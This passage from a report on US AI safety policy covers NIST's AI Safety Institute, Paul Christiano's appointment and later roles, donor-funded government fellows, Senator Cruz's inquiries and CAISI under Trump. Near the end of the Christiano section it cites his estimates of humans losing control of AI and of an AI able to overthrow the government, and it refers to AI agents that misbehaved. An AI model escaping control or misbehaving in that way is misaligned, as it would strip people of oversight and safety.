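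The policy professional who spoke to Politico objected more broadly that people concerned with existential risk used no benchmarks and so did not meet the standards of measurement science. Rumman Chowdhury, who had advised the UK Taskforce on social harms, thought the letter showed that Congress was becoming aware of "ideological and political perspectives wrapped up in scientific language". Both were right that whoever decides what to measure also decides which dangers look real. But the lack of accepted benchmarks was also a good reason to involve NIST, whose scientists specialise in creating them.

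### What became of the planned award

NIST told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". This was a retreat from the plan that Vaughan said NIST had described on 2 November. NIST does not appear to have announced any award to RAND for the institute's work afterwards. It may have paid RAND through a less visible arrangement, but doing so would have been a considerable risk while its oversight committee was watching.

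The largest award that NIST did announce went to Carnegie Mellon University, which received $6 million in September 2024 to set up a joint centre for testing and evaluating AI. A grant record at HigherGov (2024) shows that the money came from NIST's standing programme for measurement science research and was to last two years. It is unclear whether other universities competed for the centre, so the award may not have fully addressed the committee's complaint.

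Later, NIST published a notice seeking firms that could develop tests of how well AI models write software and conduct AI research. In August 2025, after the Trump administration had renamed the institute, NIST awarded contracts for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, the same field as the study that the committee had criticised. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) lists five recipients, chosen after a public solicitation. They included SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, but not RAND.

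### Christiano's career and ties

Paul Christiano's connections to the network were much better documented than the RAND award. He studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. There he helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer.

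Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on alignment theory. ARC also started ARC Evals, the UK Taskforce's model-testing partner, which later separated from ARC and became METR. Christiano was a board member and technical adviser at METR, but METR's *Paul Christiano* lists him as no longer affiliated.

When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Christiano was working at OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, as The Citizens had pointed out. By October 2023, Karnofsky was advising ARC, according to Byline Times, which also noted Christiano's public support for effective altruism. Christiano also sat on the board of Ought, a nonprofit that received $5 million in 2022 from a fund created by FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried had been one of effective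 altruism's most prominent donors before he was convicted of fraud.

Few officials had as many ties to the network as Christiano, but he also had relevant experience that few other candidates could match. The institute needed someone who could test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, and he had started one of the first groups to do this. As with the UK Taskforce, the government was hiring from a small pool of experts that the network had helped to create.

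### The report of threatened resignations

In March 2024, before the Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists were threatening to resign over it. It cited at least two unnamed sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". One said NIST had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day. The choice had reportedly come directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. According to the article, employees feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

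The article left out whether the sources worked at NIST, how many people had threatened to leave and what jobs they did, so its description could fit two disgruntled scientists or 50. Reporters often withhold such details to protect a source, and the omissions don't make the story false, but without those details readers can't judge how serious the revolt was. VentureBeat had asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment and had received no replies when it published.

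VentureBeat named nobody who had resigned, and no resignation in protest appears to have become public since. People who threaten to quit often stay, and some may have left quietly. Still, a mass departure of government scientists would have been hard to hide from a congressional committee already asking questions. When Locascio appeared before the House Science Committee in May, the threat to NIST's workforce that made headlines was a proposed budget cut, as in FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*. She told members that the institute was "fully on track".

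The reported complaints were about both Christiano's beliefs and the way he was hired, and the second complaint is stronger. VentureBeat described the post as crucial but non-political. If Raimondo picked Christiano herself, she treated a career post much like a political appointment. A month earlier, Chowdhury had praised NIST as "the adults in the room" because its people were federal employees whose jobs did not depend on who was in power.

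Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended Christiano's appointment. He pointed out that Biden's order asked NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which he called Christiano "extremely qualified". This is persuasive for designing tests of AI models but less so for expertise in the weapons themselves, since Christiano trained in mathematics and computer science and the institute would still have needed chemists and biologists. Kaushik also wrote on X that people should celebrate a quick hire because the order's deadlines required one.

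He was more cautious about what the appointment might do to NIST. He told VentureBeat that the agency had always done "methodical measurement research" and was now in "uncharted territory" in trying to test general-purpose models for hypothetical risks. He understood why its scientists were apprehensive. If an appointment drove out NIST's best scientists, he hoped Raimondo would weigh that loss and reconsider. He wanted the institute to use NIST's strengths rather than try to remake the agency.

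### Who led the institute

Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment and four others in April 2024. Kelly and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, had been in place since February. The career details in the table come mainly from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

| Leader | Post | Earlier work | Tie to the network when appointed |
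|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Economic adviser in the Biden White House | None documented |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Scientist at NIST | None documented |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | OpenAI, Alignment Research Center | Past work for Open Philanthropy, personal relationship, belief |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Defence and intelligence research agencies, University of Southern California | None documented |
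| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Commerce Department's economic development agency | None documented |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Political scientist at Stanford University | None documented |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House AI office, NIST | None documented |

Only one of the seven leaders had a documented tie to the network. Russell had worked at IARPA, the intelligence research agency that Jason Matheny directed, but a shared former employer in government is weak evidence of anyone's views on AI. Latonero had worked on the executive order and, before that, on NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. Reich's job was to bring in the views of civil society groups, which included many of the people who thought governments were neglecting bias and other present harms.

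But the seven posts differed in influence. Christiano was to design and run the tests of frontier models, focusing on abilities that might threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks he found. That job can affect the institute's technical findings far more than the chief of staff's can. The network therefore supplied a small share of the leadership but filled the post closest to its own concerns, much as it had in Britain.

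Kelly's part in choosing Christiano is unknown, but nothing in her own career suggests that the network had chosen her. An administration official told TIME that she had helped develop Biden's executive order from the start. Biden's economic staff had many reasons to want a body that could test AI, including concerns about fraud, discrimination and competition with China.

### What the institute did under Biden

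The institute began with very little money, a small fraction of what the British Taskforce had started with. Chowdhury called it an "unfunded mandate", because Biden had created it by executive order and Congress had not funded it. A bipartisan group of senators asked for $10 million in January 2024, and in March Chuck Schumer announced that the institute would receive up to that amount. Locascio told the House in May that NIST was spending $6 million on the institute and would find it "very, very tough" to continue all its work without more.

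Kelly's early plans did not closely match the network's priorities. In March 2024 she spoke of making the institute the "leading safety institute in the world", with an emphasis on international standards and synthetic content (text, images and sound generated by AI). Nextgov's *NIST's new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* (2024) describes monitoring synthetic content as a particular focus. People worried about fake images and election misinformation had pressed for such work, whereas Open Philanthropy's grantees had mostly worked on other problems.

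In July the institute issued its first draft guidance, meant to help developers assess and reduce the risks of their models. At the end of August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, and the two sides would study how to measure and reduce risks. NIST presented the agreements as building on the order and on promises that leading AI companies had already made to the administration. Like its British counterpart, the institute depended on the companies' consent.

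The agreements also made Christiano's past more relevant, because his job now included testing models from OpenAI, where he had worked for four years. British officials had never answered the question of whether he still had a financial interest in the company. If he had kept shares, federal conflict-of-interest law would probably have barred him from testing its models, so the answer mattered far more at NIST than it had on a British advisory board.

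The clearest sign of the network's ideas in the institute's work is the notice in which it sought help testing AI models' ability to do research. Christiano and others fear that AI systems able to do AI research could improve themselves faster than people can make them safe. Few people outside AI companies and AI safety groups were worried about this in 2024, and NIST probably would not have chosen the subject without advice from one or the other. But the institute could also have wanted such tests to learn how quickly AI was advancing, which matters to a government whether or not it fears a catastrophe.

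Later in 2024 the House Science Committee, still under Lucas, approved a bill to establish an AI centre in law. According to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, the centre would research and evaluate the robustness, resilience and safety of AI systems. The committee's support is better evidence of outside agreement than the institute's founding, because the committee's leaders had openly criticised the field's research less than a year earlier and were unlikely to take its claims on trust. But they supported government testing of AI, which doesn't necessarily mean they accepted any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

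The bill had not become law by November 2024, when the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was still asking Congress to formally authorise the institute. The group also complained in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the institute's resources fell short of its responsibilities. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, no law required his administration to keep the institute.

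### Where Kelly and Christiano went next

Kelly left the institute in February 2025, a year after her appointment. Insurance Journal (2025) counted the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic among her main achievements there. She later joined Anthropic, where she is head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. Her move invites suspicion because she had negotiated with the company as director, although the agreement gave the institute access to Anthropic's models and NIST announced no payment to the company. No evidence has emerged that she discussed a job while in office. Her tie to Anthropic can't explain her appointment in 2024, because it came afterwards.

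Christiano stayed on as a technical adviser when the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That administration had no loyalty to Raimondo's choices, so the fact that it kept him is some evidence that officials valued his expertise. He also returned to running ARC (MATS, *Paul Christiano*).

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and holds a large stake in it. He also joined the foundation's safety and security committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where the foundation said he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models. The second restriction is sensible, because OpenAI could gain or lose from a test of a rival's model, but it also removed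 him from the work the government had first hired him to do.

This was a much closer tie to an AI company than any he had in 2024, when NIST scientists reportedly objected to him. He no longer worked at OpenAI then, but by late 2026 he was helping to govern the company while advising the federal agency that tests its models.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and described these figures as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there was a one in three chance that an AI powerful enough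 to overthrow the government would exist within a year. The estimates are compatible, since developers might build such a system and still keep control of it.

Christiano wrote that he "now" believed the danger could arrive very soon, so his alarm seems to have grown during his years in government. He had tested advanced models there and may have seen evidence that outsiders had not. But he based his statement on public material, including OpenAI's forecast that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months and recent incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved. Readers can therefore examine his reasons without deferring to his experience at NIST.

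## Other donors who pay for government staff, and Senator Cruz's 2024 inquiry

Open Philanthropy was one of several donors paying for technology specialists in the US government. In March 2022, Politico reported that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was helping to pay for staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where Jason Matheny then worked. In late 2023, five AI companies began supporting fellows in the Senate. Some of these donors had a clearer financial interest in AI policy than Open Philanthropy did.

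### Eric Schmidt and the White House science office

*Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of Politico's findings, reports that Schmidt's charitable arm had indirectly paid two of the office's employees and that more than a dozen had been his associates. The office's former general counsel said that attempts to have Schmidt's foundation pay for staff had raised serious ethical concerns. The House Republican Conference's *Biden's Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation* quotes Politico's count of 140 people in the office, so roughly a tenth of them had some connection to Schmidt. But some of the associates had already stopped working for him, which is a much weaker connection than receiving a salary from him.

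One of the two paid employees was Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. In a letter to the office's director, Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, cited an internal email from August 2021 in which a White House official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff (Grassley 2023). Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic company, could not legally fund an IPA assignment itself. It gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, whose Day One Project placed fellows in government. Aidinoff joined the science office as one of these fellows. Six weeks later he became its acting chief of staff and the fellowship ended, so the outside money did not pay for his time in the senior post.

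Grassley noted that in December 2022 Politico had counted more than two dozen Biden officials whose pay Schmidt had helped to cover. Other donors supported them too, since the Day One Project had more than 20 backers, but White House officials sometimes treated the federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. Grassley's main objection was that Schmidt had invested in companies that AI policy would affect, including Google, the defence contractor Rebellion Defense and the software firm Abacus.AI. Grassley asked for a list of the office's IPA assignees, their written agreements and the office's communications with Schmidt's organisations.

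### Company-funded fellows and TechCongress

The AI companies funded congressional staff through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for about 50 years. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that the idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, Mundie told the head of AAAS that Congress would have no new AI specialists until the next class of fellows arrived in September 2024. He then asked friends at the companies for money. By October, AAAS had placed six AI fellows with the Senate Banking Committee and five senators, including Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

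Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money. Foundations, other nonprofits (including Horizon) and individuals gave the rest. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows. That prevents a company from picking a friendly candidate, but two of the six fellows had worked for large technology firms. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO, who had also criticised Horizon, compared the arrangement to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

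Google and Facebook were even more visibly involved in a smaller programme. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Both companies said they had not chosen the fellows or their offices. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre policy group, thought the arrangement was probably legal but almost certainly unethical.

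TechCongress tries harder to avoid such conflicts. Its founder, Travis Moore, once had to write his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill while working as a House aide. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he took them to a large technology company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". TechCongress has paid for fellows since 2016. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided its first money. By late 2023, it had taken no corporate donations for two years and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. Moore told Bordelon that an applicant who wants to work only on AI is "a red flag for us".

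| Programme | People placed | Who pays | What outsiders can learn | Donor's stake in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's support through the Federation of American Scientists | More than two dozen Biden officials | Schmidt Futures and other backers | Little, until reporters obtained internal emails | Investments in several AI companies |
| AAAS's AI cohort | Six in the Senate in 2023 | Five AI companies (about 35 per cent), foundations, nonprofits and individuals | AAAS told Politico the companies' names and combined share | Direct, since Congress was debating how to regulate them |
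| TechCongress | Nearly 100 in Congress by December 2023 | Foundations | It publishes placements, and its founder has named some donors | No company money by 2023, though foundations have policy interests |
| Horizon | More than 80 by early 2026, including some at think tanks | Open Philanthropy's donors at first, later mostly donor-advised funds | It publishes many placements but not each donor's share | A declared interest in catastrophic risk, and Moskovitz's Anthropic shares |

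By these measures, Horizon's programme was not especially large or secretive. AAAS placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and federal agencies in 2023. TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. The Washington Examiner found the same number of Horizon fellows in congressional offices. Schmidt and the five companies also stood to gain or lose much more directly from AI rules than Open Philanthropy did.

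Horizon was more unusual in relying on one set of donors early on and in focusing on the technologies those donors worried about. TechCongress recruits generalists, and AAAS seldom runs a fellowship on a single issue.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, pointed out that fellows in these programmes usually leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up expertise of its own. Moore said two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay, but fewer than a third can.

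### Cruz's letters to four agencies

On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Department of Transportation, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He suspected that donors had supplied much of the labour behind Biden's AI order. He noted in the letter to Commerce (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that the order directed agencies to take more than 100 actions. In April the White House had announced that agencies had finished everything due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz asked who had done the work, and suggested that "the answer may be" IPA assignees on outside salaries.

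The figures support only a weak inference. Cruz himself listed other ways to meet the deadlines, such as pausing other projects or giving existing employees extra duties, and he gave no reason to rule them out. NIST alone had thousands of staff. A government lawyer who spent a month on AI guidance would have helped meet a deadline without being counted among the 150 hires.

Cruz's press office also exaggerated how much work the agencies had done. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* said they had completed "all required actions", but some of NIST's guidance was not due until 270 days after the order, in late July. The inference hardly applied to the FTC. In a footnote to his letter to that agency (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz acknowledged that the order only encouraged independent agencies to act and set them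 no deadlines.

He had better grounds for thinking that the government was short of AI staff and wanted to borrow more. Cui and colleagues noted that White House officials had called workforce problems one of the biggest barriers to carrying out the order. In April 2024 a White House task force on technology hiring recommended that agencies consider expanding their use of the IPA and similar programmes. This is evidence of officials' plans, but it doesn't show who had met the earlier deadlines.

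Cruz took his evidence about particular donors from the press. He cited Politico's articles on Schmidt and Horizon, and a New York Post article by Dana Kennedy from 8 March 2024. In the headline, the Post accused effective altruists of "secretly placing followers" in Biden's White House. Citing that article, Cruz wrote that Moskovitz was using the IPA to pay the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department.

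Moskovitz's money helped place people in federal agencies, and one of Open Philanthropy's first fellows went to the Defense Department. But the claim that Moskovitz was paying them can't be checked without each assignee's written agreement, because an agency may reimburse the home employer. Taxpayers covered the whole cost of Ben Buchanan's assignment at the White House. The word "secretly" also doesn't fit the first cohort, because Open Philanthropy published their names.

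Cruz's questions were more careful than his argument. He asked each agency for:

- everyone working there under the IPA or a similar programme, with their duties and written agreements;
- the number of people hired for AI work since October 2023;
- the number of existing employees who had taken on AI work, and roughly how much of their time it took.

Full answers to Cruz's inquiry would have shown whether borrowed staff or ordinary civil servants had done most of the work, so they could have proved him wrong.

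The agencies had until 15 July to reply, and no answer appears to have become public. They had not answered earlier enquiries from the committee's staff either. Cruz was in the minority party and could not compel them to answer on his own. Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the news of the letters, suggested that they could lead to a lengthy investigation if Republicans won the Senate that year. They did, and Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order. His later inquiries included one into a different nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, over its support for the order, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

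### Why nobody has a full count

Cruz was right that the government does not keep a reliable central record of IPA assignments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had examined the problem in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022). Agencies must send the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) data on assignees who take federal appointments, but not on those who come on detail and stay on their home employer's payroll. All four agencies GAO studied made assignments only by detail. The Department of Energy counted 53 people who had joined it from outside the federal government between fiscal year 2016 and June 2019, but OPM's database contained only one of them.

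OPM had told GAO that it did not need to review how agencies used the programme, partly because its database showed that they rarely did. But the database was missing nearly all the assignments that such a review would have examined. GAO recommended that OPM collect complete figures. OPM refused, arguing that new reporting requirements would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the IPA. GAO replied that agencies, except for parts of the Defense Department, had been able to supply the figures when asked. In the *Appendix* to its budget for fiscal year 2026, OPM still rejected the recommendation and planned no action on it.

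Cruz went too far when he called the IPA a way to get "talent at no cost while avoiding oversight". GAO found that the agencies negotiated with the home employer over how to share the costs, and gave every assignee in its sample a supervisor. Officials also said they checked candidates for financial conflicts, just as they did for permanent staff. But the agencies did not give assignees the formal performance evaluations that permanent employees receive.

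The data on the programme are too incomplete to support either critics' claim that donors have filled agencies with AI staff or defenders' claim that the cases in the press are exceptional. The share of staff who come through the programme also varies widely by agency. Participants made up less than 1 per cent of the civilian workforce at the agencies GAO studied between 2016 and 2020. Those agencies did not include NSF, where assignees held nearly one position in eight in 2022, according to Cui and colleagues.

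In his letter to NSF, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released, Cruz wrote that the agency had requested funding for 1,630 IPA positions. If assignees still held about one in eight positions, NSF would have had some 13,000 positions in total, several times its real size. Cruz may have mistaken the size of the whole workforce for the number of assignees.

A complete list from OPM would still leave out fellows in Congress, and it would name each person's home employer but not necessarily that employer's donors. It would also mix very different jobs. Cui and colleagues called the recent attention to the IPA "both warranted and confused" because critics treat a temporary statistician and a senior official as the same problem. Senior officials on IPA assignments have included Biden's national AI director and the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division.

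### The letters about RAND and GovAI

In September 2024 Cruz turned to RAND's part in writing Biden's order. He told Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations RAND's Jeff Alstott had made in Senate testimony in September 2023. This was better evidence than the count of hires, because it compared what an adviser had proposed with what the government did. It still could not show who wrote the text, since White House staff could have read the testimony or reached the same ideas another way.

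Cruz asked RAND to disclose its meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023 and the documents it had given the government since January 2021, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Those records could have settled how much RAND wrote. He set a deadline of 27 September, but RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

The rest of the letter was less reliable. Cruz presented Section 4 of the order as a plan to control speech and linked it to RAND's government contracts for research on misinformation. The parts of Section 4 most like RAND's proposals dealt with reporting large training runs and computing clusters, which has little to do with online speech. Cruz also wrote that Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, although Matheny's term had reportedly ended nine months earlier.

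On 21 November 2024 Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Act requires people who try to influence American policy on behalf of a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he argued that GovAI was a British organisation whose American branch was only a "shell subsidiary". Its staff had lobbied in Washington, and it was holding a conference in San Francisco with the UK's AI Safety Institute. Draft NIST guidance on the misuse of AI models also cited GovAI's work several times.

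These facts show that GovAI was trying to influence American policy. Whether anyone had to register depends on who was acting in the United States under a foreign organisation's direction or with its money, and Cruz did not identify a particular agent. Someone could work with the UK institute without taking its orders. Open Philanthropy's support for GovAI also complicates the question of foreign influence, because an American donor was paying for part of the British organisation's work.

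GovAI said in FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. The Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would answer. Cruz had asked for documents by 12 December, less than six weeks before Garland left office with the rest of the Biden administration.

### Whether the donors shared an interest

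Cruz concluded in July that "large AI technology companies" were influencing Biden's policy from the inside to hold back competitors. The companies, Schmidt and Moskovitz did all have money in AI, and all supported government staff through nonprofits. Horizon and the five companies helped pay for the same six AAAS fellows. A costly licensing system could also have protected established developers whatever its supporters' motives, and OpenAI's chief executive openly favoured licensing.

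But Cruz had the relationship backwards when he told RAND that Open Philanthropy was "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it had made a grant to OpenAI.

The donors' causes also conflicted. Cruz complained that the science office Schmidt had helped staff was pursuing "algorithmic discrimination", and that GovAI seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy" because it listed inequality among AI's risks. Critics such as Deborah Raji had complained that Open Philanthropy's network drew attention away from those harms. People from that network had helped cut off China's access to the best AI chips, while Nvidia, which helped pay for the AAAS fellows, lobbied to keep selling chips there. Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed the licensing that Alstott had proposed.

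Cruz had accused Moskovitz's grantees of serving the AI industry, while David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's AI adviser, later attacked them for turning the public against AI. Both accusations could be partly true, because a rule that frightens investors can still help the largest companies. But finding out whom a particular official's work benefited requires looking at that official's donor and the specific policy, and the agreements Cruz requested in July would have been a good place to start.

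## The removal of Collin Burns and the return of model testing under Trump

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he inherited a testing institute that people from the AI safety network had helped to build. His officials had no obligation to the network, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, openly attacked it. Their treatment of the institute is therefore the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether a government would want advanced AI models tested without the network's allies in charge. The
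experiment is imperfect because the models also became far more capable over the same period.

### The institute's first year under Trump

In February 2025 several news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of employees who were still on probation. The plan threatened the AI Safety Institute in particular, because most of the staff at the institute, which was little more than a year old, were recent hires. It is unclear how many of them lost their jobs.

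In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute's work changed less. According to NIST (2025), CAISI would stay inside the agency and act as the AI industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems.

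CAISI also did work that suited the new administration. In September 2025 it published an evaluation reporting shortcomings and security risks in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, later praised such studies for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Comparing an American model with a Chinese one takes much the same skills as testing whether either is dangerous, so even officials who disliked talk of AI safety had a reason to keep the office.

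In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic on X of stoking fear to get regulation that would favour it. In November he attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", targeting Open Philanthropy and the network's other donors. He gave up his post in March 2026 and joined the president's council of science advisers. No public evidence connects his campaign to any change in CAISI's staff or tests.

### Who removed Collin Burns, and why

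In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI, but he was removed within days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic and, before that, had worked on alignment at OpenAI, as Paul Christiano had. Trump's officials had therefore recruited from the same small field as Biden's.

Press accounts differ on how this happened. The trade publication MeriTalk summarised the Washington Post's reporting, and PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* relayed an account from The Hill. Mitchell, who covers the White House for the conservative Daily Signal, spoke to people familiar with the matter and to the Commerce Department. Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, added what unnamed officials had told reporters.

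| Account | How Burns left | Who decided | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, summarised by MeriTalk | Officials asked him to resign | The White House, by implication | He had worked for Anthropic |
| The Hill, relayed by PYMNTS | Forced out four days after starting | The White House | His ties to Anthropic |
| Daily Signal, by Mitchell | Replaced while he was still going through onboarding | The Commerce Department | The department wanted to go in a different direction |
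| Fortune, by Goldman | Dismissed after a few days | Not stated | Trump officials said nobody had told them of the appointment |

The dispute over whether Burns ever took up the job matters little, since a new federal employee can easily spend the first four days on onboarding. The more important question is who decided to remove him. The Commerce Department had an obvious interest in presenting the change as its own, but a department rarely reverses its choice of director within a week without outside pressure. Most likely, Commerce chose Burns without consulting the White House, which objected once it learned where he had worked.

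By then the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", and Anthropic was challenging the designation in court. Goldman thought Anthropic may have made relations worse by hiring former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director.

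None of the four accounts gives effective altruism or Open Philanthropy as a reason for removing Burns. The closest thing to an ideological explanation came two months later and was about Anthropic. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between itself and the administration. The source did not mention effective altruism, though some officials may have had it in mind, since Sacks had attacked both Anthropic and the network's donors.

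Christiano stayed on at CAISI as a technical adviser despite his many ties to Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, which also counts against the idea of a purge. Officials who wanted to remove people with ties to the movement would probably have started with him. Burns had most recently worked for a company that the government was fighting in court, which is enough to explain his removal.

### Chris Fall and the vacancy after him

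The Commerce Department chose Chris Fall to replace Burns. Fall had no documented tie to the network. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. According to MeriTalk, he then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government.

Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had introduced him as "the next Director". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had taken office at NIST on 30 June. The department expected to name a permanent CAISI director within weeks.

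The administration had still not found a separate leader for the testing centre by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article. Raman was still running both NIST and the centre, which had lost other staff too.

### The testing agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, soon after Fall arrived, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that let it test their models before release and provided for joint research (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). They extended the arrangement the institute had made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under Biden. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had since renegotiated those two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

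CAISI said at the same time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The figure does not separate evaluations under Biden from those under Trump. But few of them could have come from the three agreements announced that day, so CAISI had kept testing while senior officials were still dismissing Biden's approach to AI safety, and political support for the testing returned in 2026.

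Even that support was uneven. Rozen reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department had taken the announcement off its website by 11 May. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. The reason for the removal is unclear, but officials were soon arguing openly about which agency should test AI models and how much the public should learn.

### How Mythos changed officials' minds

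The immediate cause of the change was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic at first gave it to only about 40 organisations, so they could look for vulnerabilities before attackers did. Goldman reported that fears about Mythos, along with wider worries about cyberattacks and misuse, had brought the administration close to adopting Biden-era policies it had criticised.

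The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worried about what the model might do to the financial system. According to Axios, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns, though she had not usually been involved in AI policy. She helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an order that would allow new models to be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

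These officials probably found Mythos persuasive because they could check what it did. To accept earlier warnings that AI might one day escape human control, they had to trust a forecast. With Mythos, a bank or an agency could check for itself whether a flaw the model had found was real. Mitchell cited a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, was already using Mythos in April. The government could therefore judge the model without relying on Anthropic's description.

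Changes in personnel made the reversal easier. Sacks left his post before it happened, and his ally Sriram Krishnan was due to leave at the end of June. Axios described Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person still arguing for their position in the White House. Meanwhile, officials responsible for banks and cybersecurity had gained influence. So the people most opposed to the network may not have changed their minds about testing.

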